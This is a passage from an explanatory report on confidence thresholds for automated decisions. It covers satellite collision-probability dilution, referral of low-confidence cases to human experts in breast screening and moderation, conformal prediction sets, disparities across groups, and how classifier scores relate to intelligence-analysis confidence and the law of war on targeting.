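and the share is zero if the result is negative. At the commoner threshold of 1 in 10,000, operators would detect 98% of direct hits at an uncertainty of 10 times the radius, 50% at 50 times, and none above about 71 times.

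Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general theorem. It applies when someone uses data to estimate a fixed quantity and expresses the result as an ordinary smooth probability distribution. Whatever the true value is, some false statement will almost certainly receive a high probability. This is because the distribution will put almost no probability inside a small enough region around the true value, so it must put nearly all its probability on the false statement that the value lies outside that region.

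Most such statements don't matter in practice, such as "the miss distance is not between 412.30 and 412.31 metres." Balch and colleagues accept that people must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. "The satellites will not collide" does matter, and it has the same form because it rules out only a tiny part of the positions the data allow.

Balch and colleagues conclude that calculating the probability of a non-random event is not generally safe. They are concerned with how often conjunctions that end in collision had been given a low probability. This kind of false confidence can occur even with perfect calibration, as the example of the base-rate forecaster showed. Suppose 20,000 conjunctions each have a computed collision probability of 0.00005, and one of them ends in a collision. The probability is exactly right for the group, but the two satellites that collided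 had been judged safe with 99.995% confidence.

The computed probabilities may not be calibrated either. Morris and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes every miss distance and direction was equally likely before tracking, and nobody has shown that this is true of real conjunctions. They added up the probabilities for two satellites over 2021–2024 and compared the totals with a model of debris density. The totals roughly agreed for NOAA 20, but the summed probability for ICESat-2 was much higher than the model's, so either the probabilities or the debris model must be wrong for that satellite.

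### Replies and alternatives

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the method of calculation and propose using a confidence distribution instead. This also spreads belief over possible miss distances, but it is built so that its intervals contain the true distance as often as stated, whatever that distance is. In one example, the predicted miss distance is 5, the uncertainty 2.5 and the combined radius 2. The usual method gives a probability of collision of about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%. They also simulated two satellites that were only just on a collision course. As the tracking errors grew, the usual method gave higher and higher probabilities of a miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the simulations.

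*Space Oddity?* (2021) argues that dilution affects the usual estimate of the collision probability, not the probability itself, and that this estimate tends to be too low. Carpenter and colleagues explain that random errors in two directions usually make the predicted miss distance longer than the true one. In their example, two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres are on course to collide head-on, with an uncertainty of 100 metres in each direction. Of 10,000 simulated predictions, 99.5% showed a miss, and 2% gave a collision probability below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. An operator who thought this threshold meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

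They recommend a P-value instead. This is the probability, assuming that a collision will occur, that tracking errors would produce a predicted miss at least as large as the one observed. The last column of the satellite table gives the P-value for a direct hit. It rises as tracking gets worse, so poor data can never make a conjunction look safe. If operators dismiss a conjunction only when the P-value is below 1%, they will detect 99% of direct hits at any level of uncertainty, as long as they have estimated the uncertainty correctly. However, the P-value is not the probability of a collision, and a value of 98% means only that the data do not rule one out.

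Carpenter and colleagues tested both measures on 19,317 past encounters, turning each into one artificial hit and one artificial miss. They report that the P-value separated hits from misses better. They made the misses by moving real ones closer to a hit, which does not produce the even spread that the probability calculation assumes. This difference may explain part of the P-value's advantage.

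The main objection to the alternatives is the number of manoeuvres they require. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, who work with CARA, the NASA programme that assesses these risks, examined about 11,000 conjunctions of 12 NASA satellites from 2017 and 2018. They concentrated on those with diluted probabilities. One day before closest approach, 33 of these exceeded the usual threshold. If operators had used the highest probability that better tracking could have produced, they would have had to act in 75 cases. Under a third rule, similar to one that Balch and colleagues propose, operators act unless a region of high confidence around the predicted position is clear of the other object. They would then have had to act in 335 cases.

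Hejduk and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat a diluted probability like any other and to act only when it is above the threshold. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and carry risks such as a stuck thruster, so the researchers want positive evidence of danger first. They also note that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, and that operators accept that risk every day. This comparison is weak, because accepting an unavoidable risk doesn't justify accepting an avoidable one. Their argument about the disruption and risk of manoeuvres is stronger, since operators who acted at a calibrated probability of 0.00005 would make 20,000 manoeuvres to prevent one collision.

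Morris and colleagues applied the current 1 in 10,000 threshold to conjunctions from 2021 to 2024, one day before closest approach. On average it would have detected 71% of direct hits on the Earth-observing satellite Terra, 70% on NOAA 20 and only 39% on the Fermi space telescope. A P-value cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would detect 99.99% of direct hits on all three, but a preliminary NASA analysis suggests that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A P-value cutoff of 0.1 would detect 90%, which is still more than the current threshold detects for any of the three.

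If the computed probabilities are calibrated and every manoeuvre is equally burdensome, operators will prevent the most collisions for a given number of manoeuvres by acting on the highest probabilities, although this leaves poorly tracked satellites less protected. The case for NASA's threshold therefore depends heavily on calibration, which nobody can check directly because so few collisions are on record.

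## What is done with cases below the floor

A floor prevents some wrong actions, but the cases below it still need an answer, and that answer can also be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 test cases, 700 answers met the best cutoff, including 13 mistakes, and the other 300 cases were referred to analysts. The tool would have got 85 of those 300 wrong, so without a floor there would be 98 mistakes. With the floor, the total is 88 if analysts get a quarter of the referred cases wrong, and 28 if they get only 5% wrong.

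Davis lists several options for cases below the floor. The organisation can refer the case to an analyst, discard it, reassess it with more data or a more complex model, or give a less specific answer.

Discarding a case makes sense if doing nothing does little harm and there will be another chance, for example when a satellite will photograph the same site tomorrow. In cancer screening, discarding a case would leave a woman without a result.

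An analyst who wants more data can work out beforehand how informative it must be. At 80% confidence, the odds that an object is a launcher are 4 to 1, and a 95% floor requires 19 to 1. A second sensor must therefore give a reading at least 4.75 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else. Starting from 60%, the reading must be about 12.7 times as likely. The two sensors' errors must also be independent, so a second camera under the same cloud may add almost nothing.

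Sending doubtful cases to a second model helps only if that model is better on them. Jothi's software can send a smaller model's low-confidence answers to a larger one. This would probably help with questions about how late an invoice was paid, where his smaller model was right 27% of the time and his larger one 89%. But it could do harm with counting the items in a list, where the smaller model was right 96% of the time and the larger one 63%.

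### A vaguer answer

Davis gives an example of a vaguer answer. A classifier labels a vehicle "Toyota sedan" with 61% confidence, and the floor is 90%. The labels form a tree, with all makes of sedan under "sedan", and sedans, coupes and hatchbacks under "car". The software moves up the tree until it reaches a label with confidence above the floor. "Sedan" has only 84%, so the answer becomes "car", which has 98%.

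Broadening a label can correct a mistake and never introduces one. For example, "Toyota sedan" is wrong for a Honda sedan, but "car" is correct. If the image is corrupted, the software may broaden the label to "unknown".

Adding up shares is reliable only under full calibration, so Davis and his collaborators instead estimate the confidence at each level from labelled cases. Their later method guarantees that confidence never decreases from a lower level to a higher one.

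A vaguer answer still supports a decision if every class it covers calls for the same action. "Car" is enough for someone counting cars and buses, but not for police looking for a Toyota. Davis and his collaborators applied the approach to stresses in crop plants, where a farmer could act on "fungal disease" if one fungicide treated every disease in the group. For the launcher detector, "vehicle" would be a poor fallback because it covers both launchers and trucks, the classes the analyst most needs to tell apart.

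The floor also depends on the action. If stopping a vehicle requires 90% confidence that it is a particular Toyota, 98% confidence that it is a car does not justify the stop.

### A set of answers

If there is no tree, Davis suggests adding classes from highest to lowest confidence until their total reaches the floor. "Toyota sedan" at 61%, "Honda sedan" at 23% and "Toyota coupe" at 9% add up to 93%. This set is more specific than "car", but its confidence is five points lower.

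A set of labels can meet the confidence floor without helping anyone decide. Suppose a detector assigns 48% confidence to "missile launcher" and 45% to "fuel truck". Together the two labels have 93% confidence, but an analyst still has little idea whether the object is a launcher. She may be justified in pointing another sensor at it, but not in reporting a launcher.

Conformal prediction produces sets without needing calibrated shares. The basic method has three steps:

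1. Run the classifier on n labelled cases, and for each one record 1 minus the share that it gave to the right label.
2. Choose α, the fraction of sets that may miss the right label. Sort the recorded numbers from smallest to largest and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus its share is no larger than that number.

With 99 labelled cases and α = 10%, the position is the 90th. If the number there is 0.85, each set includes every label with a share of at least 0.15. Davis's vehicle would get the set "Toyota sedan, Honda sedan". If the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, at least 90% of sets will contain the right label on average across all cases, though for this vehicle the two shares add up to only 84%.

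### Whether answer sets help people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets with 450 online participants. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw a model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. Both kinds of set contained the right label about equally often.

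People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels on every task (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and it was also more accurate than people with conformal sets on the Wikipedia names.

We can infer little from these gains about cases below a floor, because conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, which is when the model was confident. People did worse on cases with larger sets, and people without help also found those cases harder. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with large sets. For example, if 70% of sets have one label and are right 97% of the time, the other 30% need to contain the right label only 74% of the time for the average to reach 90%.

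The researchers told participants how often the sets contained the right label, but not how confident the model was in each label, so the experiment did not test whether a set is more useful than a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that a set may better convey that several labels fit the evidence, but that its best use is not fully defined. The two labels in a set could have probabilities of 89% and 1%, or 45% each, and these cases may call for different actions. With calibrated probabilities for every label, a person could calculate the average gain from each action.

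### Who receives which cases

In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use the example of an online forum that must decide which messages to flag. In the simplest arrangement, a moderator sees every prediction and accepts or rejects it. Referral saves more work because a program they call an orchestrator assigns each message to either the classifier or a moderator. With a confidence floor, the orchestrator accepts the classifier's answer if its confidence meets the floor and otherwise puts the message in the moderators' queue.

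The moderators' capacity limits how high the floor can be. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive each hour and the moderators can judge 1,000. The highest floor they can keep up with is then the confidence level that 10% of messages fall below. If mistakes are harmful enough to justify a floor that refers 3,000 messages an hour, the queue will grow by 2,000 an hour. The forum can hire more moderators, accept more mistakes, or choose more carefully which 1,000 messages to refer.

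To choose well, it must consider the moderator's chance of being right as well as the classifier's. Call these chances q and p, and suppose a mistake costs C and a moderator's time costs r. Keeping the classifier's answer costs (1 − p)C on average, while referral costs r + (1 − q)C, so referral is worthwhile when

q − p > r ÷ C

With r = 5 and C = 100, the moderator must be more than five percentage points better than the classifier. Here are invented figures for four kinds of message:

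| Kind of message | Classifier right | Moderator right | Who decides under a 90% floor | Who decides under the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 95% | 90% | Classifier | Classifier |
| Coded slang | 70% | 60% | Moderator | Classifier |
| Irony | 85% | 97% | Moderator | Moderator |
| Victim quoting abuse | 92% | 99% | Classifier | Moderator |

With 100 messages of each kind, each rule refers 200 to moderators, but the floor leads to 56 mistakes and the comparison to 39. The floor wastes moderators' time on slang that the classifier labels more accurately than they do.

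The comparison is only a way to choose who answers, and whether anyone should act is a separate decision. Neither party reaches 90% on coded slang, so a forum that forbids action below that level should leave those messages alone or look for more context.

Researchers call methods that consider only the model's reliability "learning to reject", and methods that also consider the person's "learning to defer". Calibrated confidence gives the classifier's chance of being right, p, but not the moderator's, q. Estimates of q must come from records of how moderators did on similar messages, and q may differ between moderators. If poor calibration inflates p, the classifier will decide some messages that a moderator would have judged better.

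Choosing better which cases to refer can save a lot of work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to a learning-to-defer method. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this reduced the share of patients referred from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

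### Simulated referral in medicine

Breast screening has some of the best evidence on referral. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated it on stored mammograms from the German national programme. Their system had two thresholds. Exams that scored below the lower one counted as normal, exams above the upper one counted as suspicious, and a radiologist's original decision settled the rest. These are the results for two screening sites that played no part in training:

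| Who decides | Cancers detected | Normal exams correctly judged normal | Exams the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, clearing more exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI did worse than the average radiologist overall but better on the exams where it was confident, so referring the other exams to a radiologist could beat either one alone. In the last row, the AI clears more exams, but the gain in cancers detected is gone.

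The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision and would judge the referred exams as they had originally. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not show whether the AI would catch cancers that both of the programme's readers had missed. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

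CoDoC, a system that Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to the comparison rule. It uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which clinicians do better than the AI. In a retrospective test on British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar division of labour for liver disease. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at detecting early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

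### Referral in working screening programmes

The strongest prospective evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read exams scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that reading workload fell by 44%.

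Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are an important check because screening missed some of them. They were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* quotes Kristina Lång, who led the trial, as saying that AI support can safely increase the number of cancers that screening detects. However, a radiologist read every exam with the AI's output as support, so the trial cannot separate the effect of referral from the effect of that support.

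The AI's score is also poor at identifying the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software version used in MASAI to Norwegian exams. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5%.

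In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, no radiologist read the exams that the AI rated low-risk. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women recalled for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The detection rate does not include any cancers in the unread exams, which would be found only later.

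The floor for leaving an exam unread must be extremely high. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a tool that copied the base-rate forecaster would report 99.4% confidence in "no cancer" for every exam, so with a 99% floor, every exam would go unread.

Other recent results are favourable but less certain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the kind of system that Leibig and colleagues simulated, in routine use at 12 German sites. Radiologists found about 18% more cancers with it, but they chose when to use it, so the exams read with and without it may have differed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two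 ways of letting AI replace the second reader on some exams. One reduced workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading had found, while the other reduced it by 37% and missed none.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not to replace radiologists. It also recommends that each programme validate a system locally, because accuracy varies widely between studies.

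### How much work remains

Outside medicine, Jothi's October 2026 test gives an estimate of how much work a floor can automate. His smaller model could handle 76% of answers while keeping 95% of those right. At the same accuracy, his larger model could handle 69% and Jev, a commercial competitor, 59%. Jothi ran the test himself on 10,238 answers: 5,700 from business documents he had generated, 2,000 from a public set of questions and 2,538 from a test of whether requests to an AI are safe.

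The share depends on the mix of questions. A floor of 0.8 would let through the smaller model's answers to 87% of the questions on Jothi's own documents, 57% of the safety questions and only 14% of the public set. Jothi also used the right answers to the same questions to find the cutoff for the 76%. A company would have to set its floor before knowing the right answers, and might do worse.

The smaller model was right on 87% of all answers. If 95% of its automated answers were right, then only about 62% of its answers were right in the 24% of cases below the floor. Overall accuracy would rise to about 94% if people got 90% of those cases right, but would stay at 87% if they did no better than the model.

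### What referral does to analysts

An analyst who receives only referred cases will seem less accurate than before. Suppose she is right on 95% of easy images and 70% of hard ones. If half her images used to be easy, her accuracy was 82.5%, and it now falls to 70% although her skill has not changed. A manager who compares that 70% with the tool's 98% on easy images would draw the wrong conclusion.

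A radiologist's workload may also fall by less than the share of exams the AI clears. Leibig and colleagues measured the saving in exams the AI correctly cleared, not in hours. If the AI clears 63% of exams and the remaining 37% take twice as long as the average exam did before, radiologists save only 26% of their time.

People may also stop checking cases that clear the floor. If 2% of cleared answers are wrong, a busy analyst will find nothing wrong in 49 checks out of 50 and has little reason to continue. Leibig and colleagues propose that the AI fill in a normal report for each cleared exam and leave the final decision to the radiologist. They assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every such report, so they did not measure how carefully radiologists would check.

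The proposal does guard against the opposite problem, in which the AI biases a radiologist's judgment of a referred exam. She does not see the AI's classification before she judges the exam. If she then judges it normal or benign and the AI is confident that it is suspicious, she gets a warning.

Research has measured vigilance much less than speed and accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Most reported benefits, but usually on short-term measures of task performance. The 20 studies of screening and triage focused on time, efficiency and detection. Across the whole review, 22 of the 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty found that the format mattered. Some formats increased mental effort or made the AI seem more certain than it was, which led people to rely on it too much.

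An organisation could test analysts' vigilance by mixing a few cleared cases into the referral queue without marking them. If it did this with 140 of 7,000 cleared cases, and 2% of cleared answers were wrong, analysts would see about three of the tool's errors. That sample would be too small to measure the error rate precisely but large enough to reveal a large increase. The analysts' answers would help engineers check whether the confidence scores were still calibrated.

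### Unequal effects of a floor

A floor can reduce errors overall while making a tool less accurate for some groups. Suppose a detector has learned to associate launchers with desert, and so makes confident mistakes in forests:

| Images | Right before the floor | Accepted by the floor | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 desert | 810 (90%) | 700 | 690 (99%) |
| 100 forest | 70 (70%) | 60 | 40 (67%) |
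| All 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 760 | 730 (96%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 96%, but accuracy on forest images falls from 70% to 67%. The gap between the two groups grows from 20 to 32 percentage points. This happens because the floor removes many of the correct low-confidence answers on forest images and keeps most of the high-confidence wrong ones.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Erik Jones and four colleagues found that raising the floor on real image and text classifiers often improved average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, especially when a classifier had learned a misleading association. For some groups, accuracy among the accepted cases fell. When the researchers trained classifiers to have similar accuracy across groups from the start, the floor improved accuracy for every group.

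Referral does not always widen such gaps. Leibig and colleagues found no significant loss of sensitivity with referral in any subgroup they tested, including those defined by breast density, lesion size and scanner type, although the AI alone lost sensitivity in several.

Calibrating separately for each group would lower the scores of the confident forest answers to 67%, and a 90% floor would then send those cases to analysts. This prevents the confident mistakes, but when the cases are people, such as patients or loan applicants, members of the group that the tool handles badly will wait longer for a decision. Whether they get a better decision depends on how well analysts judge their cases.

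## Model confidence in intelligence analysis and military targeting

An intelligence analyst who sees "confidence: 90%" beside an image label may read more into it than the classifier measured. Analysts usually use the word to mean analytic confidence, a rating of how sound the basis for a judgment is. A classifier's score is a likelihood, and even a perfectly calibrated score does not show whether the image is current or its source honest.

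### Likelihood and analytic confidence

US intelligence agencies must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive gives analysts a fixed set of terms for likelihood, each with a percentage range. It also lets them state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", which may depend on their sources, their logic and their understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

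Britain has a similar system. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a Probability Yardstick for likelihood and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

| US term | US range | UK term | Approximate UK range |
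|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A calibrated classifier score of 0.9 translates as "very likely" in the US scheme and "highly likely" in the UK one. In the US scheme, labels scored at 0.81 and at 0.94 are both "very likely", but if the scores are calibrated, 19% of the first group are wrong and only 6% of the second. A commander who reads "very likely" therefore cannot tell whether a label met a 90% confidence floor. The UK guidance prefers words because few judgments rest on quantitative data, so numbers would make most of them look too precise.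 That reason is much weaker for a classifier that engineers have tested on thousands of labelled images.

### A correct label on an outdated image

Suppose a classifier labels a building "military" with 95% confidence from a five-year-old satellite picture. The label is correct for that picture, but the army has since moved out and a clinic has moved in. This change does not affect the classifier's measured calibration, because engineers score each label against what the picture shows.

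An analyst needs to know what the building is now. Suppose 20% of military buildings in the region have switched to civilian use in five years, and no civilian building has become military. The chance that this one is still military is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, which is below a 90% floor even though the displayed score of 95% meets it.

Engineers could instead score the classifier against each building's current use. They would then need a separate correction for each age of image, as with the day and night images. Premise 1 can therefore hold for the question "what does this picture show?" but fail for the question the analyst has to answer.

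Even the corrected 76% leaves out three things that analysts may mean by confidence, which Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) separate in *Analytic Confidence*: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Here the evidence is weak because the picture is old. Opinions may also differ, since a colleague who thinks half of such buildings have changed use would put the chance at 48%, and one who thinks only 5% have would put it at 90%. A new picture could move the estimate close to zero or well above 90%.

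A commander most needs to know whether better evidence is coming. If a classifier's score is 76% and a satellite will pass over tomorrow, she has a reason to wait. If no better evidence will ever be available, she has to decide using that score. The score does not distinguish the two situations, but a good statement of analytic confidence would. ICD 203 already provides for reporting the picture's date, because it lists "age and continued currency of information" among the factors for describing a source.

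### How well people keep the two apart

Agencies have struggled to keep confidence separate from likelihood. A National Intelligence University paper, based on information up to April 2019 and later released by ODNI (2024), traces the trouble to the 2007 version of ICD 203, which required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies then set their own criteria. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. The ban on stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence came in 2015, after senior readers complained, but the paper found that the confusion continued. It offers the options of improving the guidance, rebuilding the concept, replacing it or doing nothing.

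The paper also shows why the two scales are hard to separate completely. In its example, an analyst reports that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but gives that judgment low confidence. The paper calls this nonsensical. An analyst with a poor basis for a judgment should not be almost certain of it. But a classifier can easily produce this combination, for example by giving 98% to a picture of unknown origin. An analyst who has low confidence in that result has to lower the 98% herself before reporting it, or her report will contain the same contradiction.

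Readers understand likelihood terms better when they can see the percentage ranges. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting ICD 203's terms on 924 people, including one with the range in brackets after the term. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of their data, also describes an experiment with 1,202 people on a similar NATO standard. People's interpretations matched the intended meanings better when they saw the ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw the words alone.

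Numbers do not seem to help people understand analytic confidence. In two experiments with 275 and 796 participants, reported in *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) presented descriptions of three overseas military operations with analysts' judgments and asked participants whether they would approve or delay each operation. Numerical ranges helped them interpret the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels. When confidence was low, participants should have given wider estimates and been more hesitant, but they did not do so correctly. In a third experiment with 510 people, Duke told participants where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and their approval then matched the confidence level better.

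Friedman and Zeckhauser got more encouraging results in the published version of their work, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. Each of the three kinds of confidence separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and inexperienced forecasters could also tell the three apart. The most likely way to reconcile this with Duke's findings is that people can use information about a specific weakness but not a bare confidence grade. If so, "the picture is five years old" will help a reader more than "low confidence". However, Irwin and Mandel (2022) noted in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* that few researchers had examined how professionals interpret low, moderate and high confidence.

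### How well calibrated analysts are

An analyst can combine a tool's calibrated score with her own judgment only if she has a fair idea of her own accuracy. The best evidence that some analysts do comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. Analysts had given each forecast a probability, and subject experts later checked what had happened.

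The forecasts pointed the right way 94% of the time and had a discrimination of 0.94. Their Brier score breaks down as

0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074

using the same three parts as before: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Giving the base rate every time would have scored 0.240, so the analysts knew a great deal. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

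Mandel and Barnes also recalibrated the analysts' forecasts, much as engineers recalibrate a classifier. They raised the odds in each forecast to the power 2.2, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.45. This changes a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 92% (odds of about 11 to 1). The typical gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the power on the same forecasts that they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new forecasts.

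A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal terms in 2,013 further forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because their questions were easy.

A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), suggests the opposite. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 probability judgments. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better by being less certain about everything.

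The two results are compatible because the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports on the analysts' own subject, while Friedman's officials answered survey questions from intuition. Friedman warns that the survey answers do not reflect real-world judgments, but the judgments of an analyst who has less than a minute for each image may be closer to those answers than to a finished report. If she is right 58% of the time when she feels 90% sure, she will far too often overrule a tool that reports a calibrated confidence of 80%. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so brief training may be part of the remedy.

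Intelligence agencies could learn which analysts have this problem by scoring their estimates, but the scoring method matters. Managers sometimes speak of an analyst's "batting average". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, consider an analyst who thinks that a ruler has a 60% chance of surviving the year. If she earns one point for naming the right outcome, predicting survival earns her 0.6 points on average. Splitting the point 60–40 to reflect her real view earns her only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so this method rewards her for sounding certain. Under the Brier score, her average penalty would be 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so she would do best by reporting her real view.

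### AI-derived intelligence in front of officials

The senior officials who receive intelligence may never see a classifier's score. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre studied what these officials want to know instead. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran an election security exercise with 16 senior British officials, using invented output from a plausible classification system.

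The officials scrutinised the AI's findings far more than they would other intelligence. They trusted the AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They thought its output justified investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Only a minority asked for details such as how engineers had evaluated the models. One official said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide.

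This is some evidence against premise 2. Most of these officials would not have known how to use a calibration figure, and they asked for corroboration and an expert in the room instead. However, the exercise was small, its scenario was fictional, and participants knew researchers were watching. It also excluded tactical decisions, where people have less time to ask questions.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts condense the technical details before passing them to officials. Analysts would reduce error rates and information about training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence both the likelihood term and the analytic confidence rating, which risks mixing the two ideas again. A model that is steadily right 85% of the time might get the same rating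 as one that averages 95% but sometimes fails badly. It would be clearer to use the calibrated probability for the likelihood term and the model's consistency for the analytic confidence rating.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) proposes adding a paragraph to ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote the report at Harvard's Belfer Center, worries that analysts will let a tool's judgment replace their own.

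His wording applies only to generative AI, so it would not cover the Air Force's target-recognition program. He deliberately leaves out the large volume of data that other software has processed. He also notes that analysts may not know that AI produced a finding they rely on. A classifier's label can then enter a report as fact, without a likelihood or a confidence rating.

Neither country's rules fill this gap. Hughes and colleagues recommended in April 2024 that the UK write guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence, but the general guidance the government published eleven months later does not mention AI. ICD 203 does not mention AI either, and its technical amendments have dealt with its ombuds office and annual training. An analyst can still apply the directive's existing rule on sources, which requires her to describe the quality of her "data" and "methodologies".

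### The standard of certainty for a target

The law of war sets no threshold for how probable it must be that a target is military. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but under the 2023 revision of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, commanders must also presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

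In US military doctrine, "positive identification" means reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a legitimate military target. President Obama's 2013 policy on strikes outside areas of active hostilities set a stricter standard, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Neither the doctrine nor the policy gives a percentage for the certainty it requires.

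A single confidence floor would not suit every target, because the harm from a mistake varies enormously and the cost formulas imply that the floor should vary with it. A floor limits only the share of attacks that are mistaken, regardless of whether they hit empty sheds or occupied homes.

Meeting a confidence floor also does not fulfil the duty to verify, which requires a commander to do everything feasible to check the target. Suppose a label has 97% confidence and a drone could photograph the building again in ten minutes without risk. Under a 95% floor the commander could attack at once, but skipping the photograph would breach the duty. Whether a target is lawful also depends on how people are using it, which a label such as "building" or "truck" does not show. The attack could therefore be unlawful even if Premise 4 held perfectly.

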